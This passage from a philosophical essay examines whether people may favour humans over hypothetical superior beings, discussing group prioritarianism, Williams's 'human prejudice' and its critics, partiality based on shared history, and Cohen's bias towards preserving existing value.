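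This protection is not very secure, however. A gain of about 5,880 to the existing being would outweigh the people's loss, and a super-beneficiary might well gain that much. Creating new beings weakens it even more. Two new beings with lives worth 1,000 each are enough to reverse the verdict, and they don't have to be that well off. Three new beings sharing the original 1,000 units equally would contribute about 54.8, which is also more than the people lose.

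A prioritarian who counts new lives in the sum treats creating someone like rescuing her from a well-being level of zero, because the first units of well-being in any life count the most. This is odd, since giving priority to the worse off makes sense as a response to people who are badly off, and nobody is badly off before she exists. A prioritarian could give priority only to people who will exist anyway, but she would then need one of the theories about creating lives that we have already considered, and would face its difficulties.

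### Priority to the worse-off group

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, tries to protect humanity's future without giving up the idea that only well-being has value. He applies prioritarian reasoning to groups instead of individuals. In one example, we can either create a nature reserve where 100 polar bears would each have 5 units of well-being a year, or destroy their habitat to build a shopping centre that would give 1,000 people one extra unit each a year. The shopping centre would produce twice as much well-being, but many people think it would be worse to eliminate the bears. We could explain this judgement by saying that biodiversity has value of its own, but Hong thinks we can explain it just as well by saying that a benefit does more good when it goes to a group with less well-being.

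His formula for the value of a population *X* that contains superior beings and humans is:

*O*(*X*) = *g*(*w*ₛ(*x*ₛ)) + *g*(*w*ₕ(*x*ₕ))

Here *x*ₛ and *x*ₕ are the percentages of all resources that go to the superior beings and to the humans, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₕ convert those resources into each group's total well-being. The function *g* converts a group's well-being into value. An extra unit of well-being always adds value, but it adds less when the group already has more.

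Hong supposes that superior beings get 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. If *g* is the square root, the best division gives superior beings 1,000 times as many resources as humans, which leaves humans with about 0.1 per cent of the total. If superior beings were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01 per cent. If *g* is a logarithm, each group gets half. Multiplying a group's efficiency by 1,000 only adds a constant to the logarithm of its well-being, so efficiency doesn't affect the best division.

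So the result depends almost entirely on the choice of *g*, and Hong doesn't claim to know which function is right. He offers a family of theories to explore what a defence of humanity based only on well-being would look like. If *g* is the square root, none of the hundred people in the earlier replacement sequence remain. Replacing the last person with ten superior beings still raises the total value, from about 3,156 to about 3,162, because the best division would leave humanity only a tenth of the resources one person uses. Starting with ten thousand people, about ten would remain. With a logarithm, fifty of the original hundred remain, alongside five hundred superior beings.

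In the improvement case, Hong's theory helps the people less than ordinary prioritarianism does, because it protects a minority from a majority, and superior beings will be the minority when they first appear. The hundred people have 10,000 units as a group and would fall to 9,000, while the superior being is a group of one with only 1,000. If we take the square root of each group's total, humanity loses about 5.1 and the being still gains 13.1, so the policy is an improvement. Humanity's loss outweighs the gain only when the superior beings' total exceeds 9,000, for example when there are ten of them with lives worth 1,000 each.

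This problem could be worse if a group's past well-being affects its priority, as Hong accepts. If two people, one Egyptian and one not, are equally well off now, it may do more good to give a chocolate bar to the one whose people have had less well-being throughout history. Hong regards this as an advantage, because it helps to explain why we should compensate groups for past oppression. But a new kind of being has no past, so if the happiness of all earlier humans counts towards our group's total, the newcomers will have an even stronger claim to priority over us.

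### Which groups count?

If each individual forms a separate group, Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes something like the total view. He therefore needs a reason to divide the world into humans and superior beings. Nobody thinks that people whose surnames begin with K deserve priority as a group. Hong suggests that groups matter when membership helps to explain large differences in well-being, as race and sex often do. By that test, humans and superior beings clearly belong to different groups. But he doesn't think a group must pass this test to matter. Cantonese speakers in China may be a distinct group with a claim to their own schools even if they are as well off as everyone else, and Hong thinks humans might have a similar claim if they lived among a large population of artificial beings who were no happier than humans.

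He also argues that we can't decide which groups matter without relying on our judgments about which distributions are better. For example, we rule out the group of people with exactly Bob's level of well-being because it would be absurd to give someone priority for belonging to it. This is a reasonable way to refine a theory, but it weakens the theory as an argument against replacement. If we count humanity as a group that matters partly because we judge that losing it would be bad, the theory gives someone who doesn't share that judgment no reason to change her mind.

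The theory also seems to reward the creation of new groups. Suppose a population has 1,000 units of well-being, and we split it in two by oppressing bald people very slightly. If we take square roots, the original population has a value of about 31.6, while the two groups, with almost 500 units each, have a combined value of about 44.7. Hong agrees that it would be ridiculous to call this an improvement, so he treats populations with different groups as incomparable. In our creation case, the policy then makes the world neither better nor worse if the being is the first of its kind. Once both groups exist, we can compare outcomes again, and Hong can say that it would be worse for humanity to die out.

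Hong admits that this has the unwelcome implication that forming a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. It also leaves a loophole, because if we replaced each human with ten superior beings who belonged to a new group of their own, no replacement would make the outcome worse. Hong thinks we can ignore this possibility, since we would have to treat each new group completely differently in social life. But Shiller expects artificial creatures to differ from one another far more than humans do, and if he is right, creating a great many groups might not be so difficult.

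### The Few and the Masses

Hong's own hardest case, which doesn't involve artificial beings, compares two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. We can use a rare resource either to double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or to add one more royal, whose life would be just okay. The Masses are so numerous that their total well-being far exceeds that of the Few. Hong concedes that if *g* levels off quickly enough and the Masses are numerous enough, his theory implies that we should create the royal.

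The function that values a group's well-being would have to level off faster than either of the functions he uses to divide resources. When a group's well-being doubles, its square root rises by about 41 per cent, which is an enormous gain for an enormous group. Its logarithm always rises by about 0.69, and adding one okay life to a group of fabulously happy royals can't raise theirs by that much. The bad result appears if, for example, we give a group with *w* units of well-being a value of −1/*w*. Suppose ten royals have lives worth 1,000 each and a million people in the Masses have lives worth 1 each. Adding a royal whose life is worth 100 then does about twice as much good as doubling the well-being of everyone in the Masses.

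The square root has a similar problem when the benefit to the Masses is smaller. If two million of them would share 1,000 units, giving the royal 100 units does more good by this measure. A prioritarian who counted individuals would help the Masses here, since each of them is so badly off.

Hong considers two replies. We could measure a group's well-being so that extra people add less and less once the group is large, and the Masses no longer have more than the Few. Or we could accept the result. Hong says that compared with insects, we are the Few and they are the Masses. A theory that always favoured the Masses might therefore require us to give everything we have to insects, while one that always favoured the group with the happiest members would require us to give everything to superior beings. He thinks his own view is a reasonable compromise, and that humanity's survival is worth some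 counterintuitive results.

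## Is belonging to the same kind a reason to favour someone?

Every consideration that has favoured the hundred people so far would also favour a hundred superior beings in the same position. But many people would oppose the policy for the simpler reason that the hundred are human and so are we. If that is a reason, it is an agent-relative one, because the superior being isn't human and so doesn't share it. The fourth assumption, that reasons to promote well-being are the same for everyone, would then be false.

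Even a weak reason to favour one's own kind would decide the running case, which is otherwise a tie. An official who gives human losses just one per cent more weight should reject the policy. But it would be wrong for an official to give the losses of white people one per cent more weight, and it isn't obvious why being human is a better reason for extra weight than being white.

### Important to whom?

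Bernard Williams defends a preference for humans in *The Human Prejudice*, a late lecture published after his death. He thinks there is no standpoint of the universe, and that many critics wrongly suppose that anyone who favours humans must believe humans matter more from that standpoint.

People have imagined humanity's place on a cosmic scale of importance in several ways. Petrarch and other Renaissance humanists celebrated human dignity and excellence. Luther thought we were wretched and fallen, but also that our fall was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small and short-lived we are in a vast and pitiless universe. Williams suspects that even Russell was placing us on such a scale, only very near the bottom. Doing so confuses having no cosmic scale of importance with ranking low on one.

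If there is no cosmic scale of importance, people who favour humans can say that humans are more important *to us* without claiming that they are more important absolutely. Korsgaard starts from much the same thought and concludes that we have to respect whatever is good for any creature. Williams concludes from it that we don't need a cosmic justification for caring most about one another.

Giving up the cosmic scale removes an objection to favouring humans, but it doesn't give us a reason to favour them. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that someone who judges that humans are *not* more important than other creatures is also judging from a human point of view. She can think that suffering is bad whoever feels it without taking a cosmic standpoint. So the official may care more about the hundred people than about the superior being and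 still ask himself whether he should.

### A reason with nothing behind it

Williams thinks the official's question has a very short answer. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can for that reason alone. Nobody asks first whether they are clever or self-aware. "It's a human being" works as a reason, and we don't normally support it with any other.

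One might try to justify favouring humans by pointing to what is special about us, such as language, culture and technology. Williams accepts that these differences are real, but he can't see how they justify the way we treat other animals. It is hard to explain why having a literature should entitle us to eat them, unless it is simply better for literature to flourish than for the activities of other species to flourish. Similarly, people who use insecticides would have to claim that it is better for us to flourish than for the insects, whose variety is one of the most spectacular results of evolution. Williams thinks both claims rely again on the cosmic scale of importance.

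Williams makes the same objection to Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher best known for attacking "speciesism", the practice of giving some beings' interests more weight because of their species. Singer thinks that killing a human is usually worse than killing another animal because most humans are *persons*, beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time. Williams asks why self-awareness should matter morally when being human does not. If it matters because we value it, we also value human beings. If it matters because the world is better for containing it, we are again imagining that the universe approves of us.

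This argument is more useful against superior beings than against animals. Someone who bases our importance on self-awareness and reasoning has to worry that a being with more of both might be more important than we are. Williams thinks the being's abilities are irrelevant, because we never favoured one another for ours.

Williams also argues that nobody could live by the impartial standard that the critics prefer. Utilitarians often picture that standard as an observer who knows about all the suffering in the world, takes it on equally, and wants as little of it as possible. Williams asks what it would be like to do this even for a few seconds, with every creature's pain as vivid to us as our own. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is a condition of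 our sanity, not a prejudice.

Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu both reply that this observer is a caricature. Most utilitarians count happiness as well as suffering, and an observer who felt both would want to destroy the world only if life on the whole was not worth living. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams with a question from *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan asks his brother whether he would torture one small child to make everyone happy in the end, and his brother says no. Grau suspects that anyone who felt all the world's pain would find its pleasures little consolation.

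Grau may be right about how it would feel, but we don't have to feel people's pain to count it. An ambulance dispatcher would be useless if she shared every caller's agony, but she can still treat all of it as equally urgent. The official, too, only has to compare two outcomes. If equal concern required us to share everyone's experiences, it would be impossible among humans as well, and Williams doesn't think we should give up on human rights.

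### Visitors from space

Williams ends with a case in which intelligent creatures, who can also argue, arrive from another planet. If they want to kill us, he thinks the ethical question is easy, since we may defend ourselves. He mentions Nozick's suggestion that visitors much cleverer than us might claim a right to eat us, as we eat animals, and says it would be crazy to debate their rights at all.

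Williams's harder case involves benevolent, reasonable creatures who have been far more successful than we have at running peaceful societies. They have found that such societies are unstable if one species asserts itself too much or keeps too much cultural independence. So they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams imagines a dispute between collaborators, who accept the plan, and resisters, who organise under the slogan "Defend humanity".

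The resisters appeal to loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists appeal to loyalty to the Basques. Williams thinks we already have this ethical concept and use it whenever we give special consideration to people because they are human. We have never had to make it explicit, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

The collaborators may say they are following principles any rational being could accept. Williams answers that such principles might not tell two very different species how to live together, and that the best arrangement might be to keep apart and agree not to attack each other. If we do live together, and the visitors are right about the harm our prejudices do, the collaborators should agree to give those prejudices up. But the visitors might conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe won't improve until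 we are gone. If the collaborators hesitate then, Williams doesn't see how they can be sure their hesitation isn't one more self-serving prejudice. At that point, he says, the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

Singer's answer, which Grau quotes, is "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge could see no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he thinks we should reject loyalty to our species, as we should reject loyalty to a tribe. Savulescu says morality might require us to give way, but self-interest is a separate source of reasons and could justify refusing, as it might justify a soldier in deserting. Grau objects that this does not answer Williams's question, which was whether someone with universal principles could defend resistance *morally*.

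Many people who don't think that being human is a reason for anything could still refuse to collaborate with the visitors. A principle that forbids killing the innocent to improve the world is as universal as the principle of maximising well-being, and it would justify us in resisting. It would also protect the visitors if we planned to make the universe more peaceful by getting rid of them. The collaborators have no answer to the visitors only if they accept that good enough results can justify anything, which is why Williams expects utilitarians to join them.

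His question also has less force in the running case, where nobody is under attack and the policy takes from some to give to another. A rich man who opposes a tax might ask other rich people which side they are on, and they could reasonably answer that they first want to know whether the tax is fair.

### Would the argument defend racism too?

Williams expects favouring humans to be compared with racism, and gives two reasons for thinking that the cases differ. One is that racists have rarely treated "he's black" as a reason that needed no support. At first they discriminated without feeling any need to explain why, and when they had to explain, they made up claims about intelligence or moral weakness. Those claims were false and self-serving, but they were at least the right sort of consideration. People who favour humans don't seem to need any such justification.

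Savulescu replies that this is an accident of history. A racist could drop the false claims about intelligence and treat whiteness as a reason in itself. His preference would then have the same structure Williams describes, but it would be no better. Savulescu also explains why we have never needed to justify favouring humans. As far as we know, only humans can understand the claim that someone is human, and they are the ones who benefit from it. Racists had to justify themselves because their victims could demand a justification.

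Grau thinks Savulescu has misread Williams, who was describing how these attitudes work in human life, not how they must work. A fact about us can be deep even if it could have been otherwise. This is a fair defence of what Williams wrote, but Grau admits that it doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice, which is the point that matters here. If prejudiced and unprejudiced preferences can both lack a further reason, we can't tell which kind ours is from the fact that it lacks one.

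Williams's other, more interesting reason is that the only question there could be about animals is how we should treat them, since they can't argue with us or tell us how they think we should behave. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how "we" should treat "them" would already be prejudiced. So our relation to animals isn't like one race's relation to another.

But this difference disappears if the superior beings can talk. They could tell the official that his preference for the hundred people is unfair, and he would owe them a reply. Williams sees this, and says that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat the visitors would have seriously underestimated the problem. So his best reason for separating the human prejudice from racism applies to sheep, but not to the beings that the equal-weight claim is about.

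In *Outsiders*, a chapter on what we owe to people in other countries, Singer proposes that we accept a kind of partiality only if we can justify having it from an impartial perspective. He points out that duties to one's own race once seemed obvious to many people, including Sidgwick, who wrote that perhaps we should be kinder to our own race than to others. If the strength of that intuition was no evidence for it, the strength of our other intuitions about loyalty isn't evidence for them either.

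Love between parents and children easily passes the test. Some early kibbutzim, socialist collectives in Israel, raised children together in a separate house and frowned on parents who showed special affection for their own, but mothers crept in at night to hold their sleeping children. Suppressing such love takes constant pressure and causes guilt, and children are usually better off with parents who love them than with paid staff. Friendship passes because hardly anyone can live a good life without it. Loyalty to one's race fails because it has led to terrible crimes and done little good, and desegregation in the American South showed that people can overcome it.

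We can't say confidently whether loyalty to humanity would pass this test, because nobody has lived with superior beings. It might be hard to suppress, like parental love, or do damage, like racism. Even if it passed, the official could favour the hundred people only as far as an impartial observer would approve, which is less than they wanted. The being's interests would still count equally in deciding how much favouring to allow. Someone who doubts that all our reasons are agent-neutral won't accept that only impartial benefit can justify a loyalty.

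Williams complained elsewhere that a man who visits a sick friend because it promotes the general good has "one thought too many". Singer replies that we needn't have that thought at the bedside, but that philosophers who never have it have one thought too few. Singer seems right that we need some way to criticise our loyalties. Williams doesn't deny this, since he warns about the coercion, lies and violence that often go with appeals to group identity. But he gives no account of which groups deserve loyalty, so he can't explain why our own kind does.

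In *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, McMahan says he found the lecture profoundly disappointing. He accepts that special relations give us reasons, but thinks the strength of those reasons depends on how significant the relation is. We have much stronger reasons to help our children than our fellow citizens. Williams never asks how significant it is to be of the same species. McMahan places it next to being of the same race, among the least significant relations.

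McMahan also distinguishes helping from harming. A father has much stronger reason to save his own child than a stranger's, but his reason not to kill a stranger's child is hardly weaker than his reason not to kill his own. If species membership works the same way, it might allow us to help humans first, but it would hardly weaken our duty not to harm anyone else. McMahan uses this to argue that loyalty to humans can't excuse what we do to animals in farming. The distinction also applies to the official who turns down the policy. He is only declining to give the being 1,000 units, and loyalty would be a much worse excuse if he took 1,000 units from the being to give each person 10 more.

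### The burning building

Savulescu also denies that Williams's own example shows what Williams thinks it does. If we heard that the human beings trapped in the burning building were permanently unconscious, far fewer of us would feel that we must send every available fire engine. He concludes that in the original case we were assuming that those inside were persons, with the valuable capacities persons have, and that these capacities were what moved us.

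The new case shows that being human isn't the only thing that matters to us, but Williams never said it was. The case also changes more than one thing at once, because permanently unconscious people have little or nothing to gain from a rescue. We might therefore be less eager to save them even if we cared about them *because* they were human. Similarly, someone who loves her sister might not risk her own life to save her sister's body, and this wouldn't show that she loved consciousness rather than her sister.

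To find out whether being human matters, we should keep capacities the same and vary only the species. We could ask whether to rescue a permanently unconscious human or a permanently unconscious pig, and I expect most people would choose the human. We could also ask whether to rescue a human person or an equally intelligent and benevolent alien. This comparison is much closer to the running case, and Savulescu himself has written with two colleagues that one might permissibly save the human.

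He also says that we reveal what we value when we disconnect the feeding tubes of people with very severe brain damage. Grau doubts this shows that we place no value on their lives, and he thinks that if practices are evidence, we should look at more of them. His main example comes from Cora Diamond's essay *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978). We don't eat our dead, even when they have died in accidents and their flesh would be good to eat. A theory based on interests or capacities has trouble explaining this, since a corpse has neither. Diamond thinks we learn what a human being is partly by learning that people are not food, that they have names, and that they should have funerals. On her view, we don't first discover some property of humans and then infer from it how to treat them.

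A critic can answer that the practices may need correcting. McMahan, whom Grau quotes on this, asks whether our funerals count against his theory or his theory gives us reason to rethink them. Even if Diamond is right, her examples show only that humans matter to us in ways that don't depend on their capacities, not that we may put humans ahead of other beings who matter to us in the same ways. A superior being that had lived among us for years, with a name and friends, could matter to us in those ways, and hardly anyone would propose to eat it when it died.

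Savulescu most often objects that species is an arbitrary category, a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. He thinks that if we discovered that half of the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't care very much, so species can't be what matters to us. Grau agrees that chromosomes don't matter, but he says that Williams and Diamond mean the everyday idea of a human being, which people had long before they knew about genes. He thinks we would still count our silicon neighbours as human in that sense. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) also answers Savulescu on Williams's behalf.

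This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes the category much less useful for excluding superior beings. If silicon people are human because they live, talk and grieve as we do, then enhanced descendants who still lived that way might be human too, however much better their lives were. In that case, the official could not exclude them by favouring "humans". The everyday idea would still exclude a mind with nothing like a human life, but it would be unclear whether many beings in between counted as human, because nobody has ever had to use the idea to classify them.

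### What psychologists have found

Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber studied whether people who discount animals' interests tend to hold other prejudices. *The Moral Standing of Animals* (2019) reports five studies of online and student samples. They measured speciesism by asking people how far they agreed with six statements, such as that animals always count for less than humans, or that humans have the right to use animals however they want. People's scores stayed much the same over four weeks. Those with higher scores also tended to score higher on racism, sexism, homophobia and social dominance orientation, a liking for hierarchies between groups.

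These results don't show that it is wrong to favour humans, because the same disposition can lead people to both justified and unjustified beliefs. Suspicious people, for example, may be more likely than others both to lock their doors and to believe in conspiracies, but that is no argument against locking doors. The questionnaire also measures a harsher view than Williams's. He thought that concern for animals was part of being humane, so someone who agreed with him could reject the statement that we may use animals however we want.

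The correlation matters to someone whose only evidence for favouring humans is that it feels right. If that feeling comes from the same disposition that makes favouring white people feel right to a racist, she should trust it less. But a correlation across many people can't establish where her own feeling comes from. She may favour humans for reasons unrelated to liking hierarchies, as many people who detest racism do.

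Caviola, Faber, Stefan Schubert and Guy Kahane later asked more directly what people's preference for humans depends on. In *Humans First* (2022), most of the more than two thousand participants gave priority to humans over animals, even when the animals were said to have equal or greater mental capacities. This is evidence against Savulescu's suggestion that we care only about the capacities of persons. Participants gave some extra weight to higher capacities, but this wasn't the main reason they favoured humans.

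Many of them also thought that *every* individual should put its own species first, while some thought that humans had greater value in an absolute sense. So both the agent-relative and the agent-neutral defences of favouring humans have supporters among ordinary people. The number of supporters doesn't show whether either defence is right, as the history of opinion about race shows.

### Humanity as a shared history

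Perhaps the official can give a better argument by saying what connects him to the hundred people. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) base the best argument available to people who oppose changing human nature on a theory about relationships. On this theory, a woman has special reason to save her mother from a fire because their relationship is valuable in itself. Merely having the same skin colour as someone isn't a valuable relationship, so it gives no such reason.

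Merely having the same kind of body isn't a reason to favour someone either. Most humans never meet, so Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu turn to Thomas Hurka's defence of partiality towards one's nation, where most citizens never meet either. Hurka (1997) bases reasonable partiality on both the goods that people have produced together and the history they have shared in doing so. A former SS soldier has a long history with his old comrades, but what they did together was evil, so it gives him no reason to favour them. A man also has no reason to favour a perfect copy of his wife, who has all her good qualities but has never shared anything with him.

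Fellow citizens have little close contact, but they may have achieved a great deal together, for example by creating a national health service. Hurka thinks this can justify some partiality, though less than we owe to people we have both achieved things with and been close to.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu extend both bases to the whole species. Humans have produced science, the arts and a great deal of well-being, and most people think the good in our history outweighs the evil. Humans also share the part of biological and cultural history in which they developed the capacities that make them persons. Chimpanzees share only an earlier part of our biological history. Dogs and horses have had a place in our culture, but they took no part in developing those capacities.

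Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu also offer a forward-looking reason for favouring our own kind, drawing on John Cottingham's work on partiality. Cottingham thinks that a kind of partiality is justified if any plausible plan for human flourishing would have to include it. They suggest that our lives get some of their meaning from a common human enterprise, in which we exchange ideas and carry on traditions with people we will never know. If so, each of us would be worse off without the others. They admit that this reason may not apply to someone who doesn't expect to benefit.

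It is less clear how much partiality these reasons support. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu usually treat them as weaker than the reasons we have to respect any person, so they only break ties, such as when we can save either one human or one equally worthy alien. A tie-breaker would be enough to reject the policy in the running case, but, like Sidgwick's, it would be outweighed by any larger gain. Yet they also say that we might save humanity instead of an alien civilisation that is objectively *more* valuable, at least up to a point, just as someone may save her family instead of doing the most good. A tie-breaker can't justify that, so they need to claim that the relationship itself gives human losses some extra weight.

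Belonging to the same kind seems too weak a relationship to justify much favouritism. Citizens can vote and pay taxes towards the health service, but nobody alive today helped to develop language or reasoning. Someone whose people have lived on a remote island for thousands of years, without contact with the rest of us, had no part in modern science, and we had no part in anything her people have made. We share with her an inheritance from distant ancestors. Two cousins who have never met also share an inheritance, and most of us would feel that we owed a newly discovered cousin something, but not a great deal.

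If inheritance is enough to justify partiality, it may also justify racial partiality, since people of one race can also share ancestors and a history. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think it is clear that racial partiality doesn't rest on a valuable relationship, but sometimes it may. Black Americans share a history of struggle against slavery and segregation, and what they achieved together was very good. When they show special concern for one another because of that history, it doesn't look like racism. White people also share ancestors, but what they have done together *as white people* has largely been to exclude and exploit others. Hurka's theory can explain this difference, because it bases partiality on what people did together. That is an advantage over Williams, who remarks that we often approve of group loyalty in subordinate groups and object to it in dominant ones, but leaves open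 why.

By the same test, human solidarity can look good or bad depending on whom it is set against. Much of what we have done together to other animals is nothing to be proud of, and loyalty that helps us continue it resembles that of a dominant group. Among far more powerful beings, we might be the ones who needed to stand together. But superior beings needn't be powerful or have done us any harm. If they were few and defenceless and we were in charge, a call to defend humanity would again resemble the loyalty of a dominant group.

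Our shared history also won't always belong to humans alone. Suppose a superior being has lived with humans for two hundred years, learned their languages, cured some of their diseases and mourned many of its friends. It has done more for the common enterprise than nearly any human. By Hurka's two bases, the official has as much reason to favour this being as to favour a hundred strangers, and perhaps more if he has worked beside it for years. A defender of humanity could insist that only the ancient period when our ancestors first became persons counts, but she would then be giving ancestry more weight than anything people have done together, which is the kind of preference the theory was supposed to replace.

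In the creation case, the being has no history with anyone, and Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think partiality might have more force there, since nobody is harmed by not coming into existence. But a newborn human has no shared history with us either. We count her as one of us because she has parents and will grow up among us, and the people who made a superior being might bring it up in the same way. The relationship account therefore gives us more reason to favour humans over strangers from another planet than over beings we had made and raised as our children.

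## May we prefer human successors to better ones?

The hundred people in the running case are alive, and the official may have lived and worked among them. Suppose that they are growing old, and he has to decide who will live in their valley after them. The valley can support either a hundred more humans with lives worth 100 units each, or a hundred superior beings with lives worth 1,000 units each. The current residents lose nothing either way.

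The official's loyalty to the hundred doesn't help him choose between the two groups of successors. The next humans don't exist yet, so they have no more history with him than the superior beings do, and they would miss no more by never existing. If he is neutral about new lives, neither group's happiness gives him a reason to create it. If he isn't, the superior beings' well-being, which would be ten times as great, favors creating them. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, and that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them. In the valley, others will survive the hundred whichever group the official chooses.

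The official could ask the hundred what they want. Most of them would probably like grandchildren, which is a reason to let them have some. But that reason would disappear if they came to prefer superior beings, and many people think that preference would be a mistake.

### A bias towards what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. This bias might explain why we may prefer human successors to better ones. Someone who wants only to maximise value is indifferent between adding something worth 5 units without losing anything and destroying something worth 5 to make room for something worth 10, because both raise the total by 5. Cohen thinks that destroying the old thing is still a loss.

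*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* begins its argument with his main example, a college that exists to give undergraduates an excellent education. Some new professors want it to admit doctoral students, because this would improve the undergraduates' education. An older professor replies that they should consider what the college *is* as well as what good it could do. Teaching only undergraduates is part of its identity, which many of its members want to preserve, and the college is also a valuable social creation.

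The professor is appealing to two kinds of value that Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) describe in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*. A thing's *personal value* depends on its relation to the people who value it. A family may keep a rickety dining table because a relative they loved built it, though nobody else would want it. A thing has *particular value* when we value it as the particular valuable thing it is. Suppose we could build a more magnificent Great Pyramid, but only on the site of the present one. If the present pyramid has particular value, we may have sufficient reason to leave it alone even though the new one would be better.

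Only personal value gives us agent-relative reasons. A stranger has no reason of her own to preserve the family's table, but everyone has some reason to preserve the pyramid. So if humanity has particular value, even the superior beings have a reason to want it to continue, whereas if it has only personal value, only humans have that reason.

The bias is not absolute, and Cohen thinks we may be right to accept a replacement that is good enough, celebrating what we gain and lamenting what we lose. In an earlier version of the essay, he declined to say how far we should honour this truth in practice when it conflicts with other truths. Harry (2007) partly disagreed with that refusal in *The Truth in Conservatism*. Without an answer, the official can't tell how much better the superior beings' lives would have to be.

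### Is humanity something that already exists?

Cohen applies both kinds of value to human beings. He wouldn't want genetic engineers to remove all our bad features, such as envy, partly because those features help make us the particular creatures we cherish. He thinks we have one reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain form of value, and another because "they are us".

This doesn't yet help the official. A bias towards existing things protects the hundred people, but nobody is threatening them, and the humans who might follow them would be as new as the superior beings. Cohen's argument applies to the valley only if humanity is itself an existing thing that outlasts its members. A college, for example, outlasts its students, who all leave within a few years, but it would have to close if it stopped admitting new ones. According to *‘Humanity’*, most people, when pressed,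 think of humanity as something like a corporate body, and not just as all the humans now living.

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Frick compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to this value. The second reason fits Frick's denial that we have reason to create people just because they would be happy. An orchestra needs new players to survive, but that doesn't make an orchestra of a thousand better than one of eighty.

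If humanity is valuable in this way, the official has a reason to choose *some* human successors, but no reason to fill the valley with them. The small human communities Shiller was willing to keep might satisfy someone who values humanity as we value the pyramid, but perhaps not someone who values it as the family values its table.

Pugh and colleagues doubt that Cohen's view can support a sweeping objection to changing human nature, and their criticisms also apply to the valley. One difficulty is saying what we would be preserving. If it is human nature, we have to explain why a set of traits that evolution happened to select is valuable in itself. If it is rationality and self-consciousness, superior beings can have those too. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* suggests that we could still value the existing bearers of these capacities as such,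 but then the argument depends entirely on humans having existed first.

Perhaps this is only status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are because they are that way. To check, suppose superior beings had always lived in the valley, and could have either children like themselves or still better successors of another kind. Cohen's bias would favour their children. A person who accepts the bias for humans but not for the superior beings is favouring humans, even if she says she wants to conserve what exists.

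The bias isn't obviously irrational if we apply it consistently, since Cohen never claims that the existing thing is the best one. But his examples may persuade us only because we are fond of the things in them. Hardly anyone would exchange her friends for better ones, and the fact that they are *her* friends can explain this. It doesn't follow that people with no attachment to existing things have reason to preserve them. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, thinks this wider claim can be defended. He distinguishes three explanations of why we should preserve valuable things that we could replace, raises problems for two of them, and argues that the third, object-affecting conservatism, can solve these problems.

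Cohen's bias also allows considerable change to human nature. Pugh and colleagues say that enhancement usually aims to improve human nature rather than replace it wholesale. Ageing weakens our minds and senses, so technologies that extend life may preserve much of what we value in being human. The bias is also defeasible, so other reasons could override it if we had to change human nature to stop a small group from destroying everyone. Someone who shares Cohen's attitude could therefore reject superior successors and still welcome humans who lived for three hundred years.

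Robert Adams suggested in 1979 that we may legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species. He made this brief remark in an article on the problem of evil that also discusses Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child. Adams thinks she could reasonably prefer her actual life to a very different one with sight and hearing, even if that life would have been better, because the things she cared about belonged to the life she had.

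Keller's preference is reasonable, but it would have been a terrible reason for her parents to refuse a cure when she first fell ill. The official seems more like the parents, because he is choosing for individuals who don't yet have lives to be attached to. He can appeal to Keller's kind of reason only on behalf of people who are already attached to a human world.

### What the living would lose

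Samuel Scheffler thinks such attachments are our strongest reasons for caring about the future. In lectures at Oxford in 2015, and in his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he complains that philosophers have focused too much on ranking possible populations. He offers four other kinds of reason to want people to survive and flourish after us. The first is that we love humanity. The second is that we have an interest in future people's survival, because much of what we do would make less sense without it. The third is that we value traditions and activities that only they can continue. The fourth is reciprocity, since we depend on them for the meaning of what we do and they depend on us for the conditions they will live in.

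Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that the world will end soon after our own deaths, and expects that many of us would lose heart in what we are doing. According to Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that in this respect our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race.

We can change the thought experiment so that superior beings will take over when the last humans die. A doctor seeking a cure for a human disease would still have nobody to cure, but a mathematician might have better readers and a composer better listeners. So the reasons of interest and value depend largely on whether our successors will carry on what we care about, and only love of humanity clearly requires them to be human. Some superior beings might be more faithful to what we care about than our own grandchildren, who often abandon what their grandparents loved.

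This love can't be love of the future humans themselves. Scheffler thinks attachment requires acquaintance, so we can't value the children we may have one day as we value those we have. On his view, our concern for the future comes from attachments to things that exist or have existed. Hilary Greaves objects that he describes how future generations already matter to us, whereas the usual question is whether they *should*. Her objection applies especially in the valley, because the official already knows that people care about having human successors and is asking whether they have good reason to.

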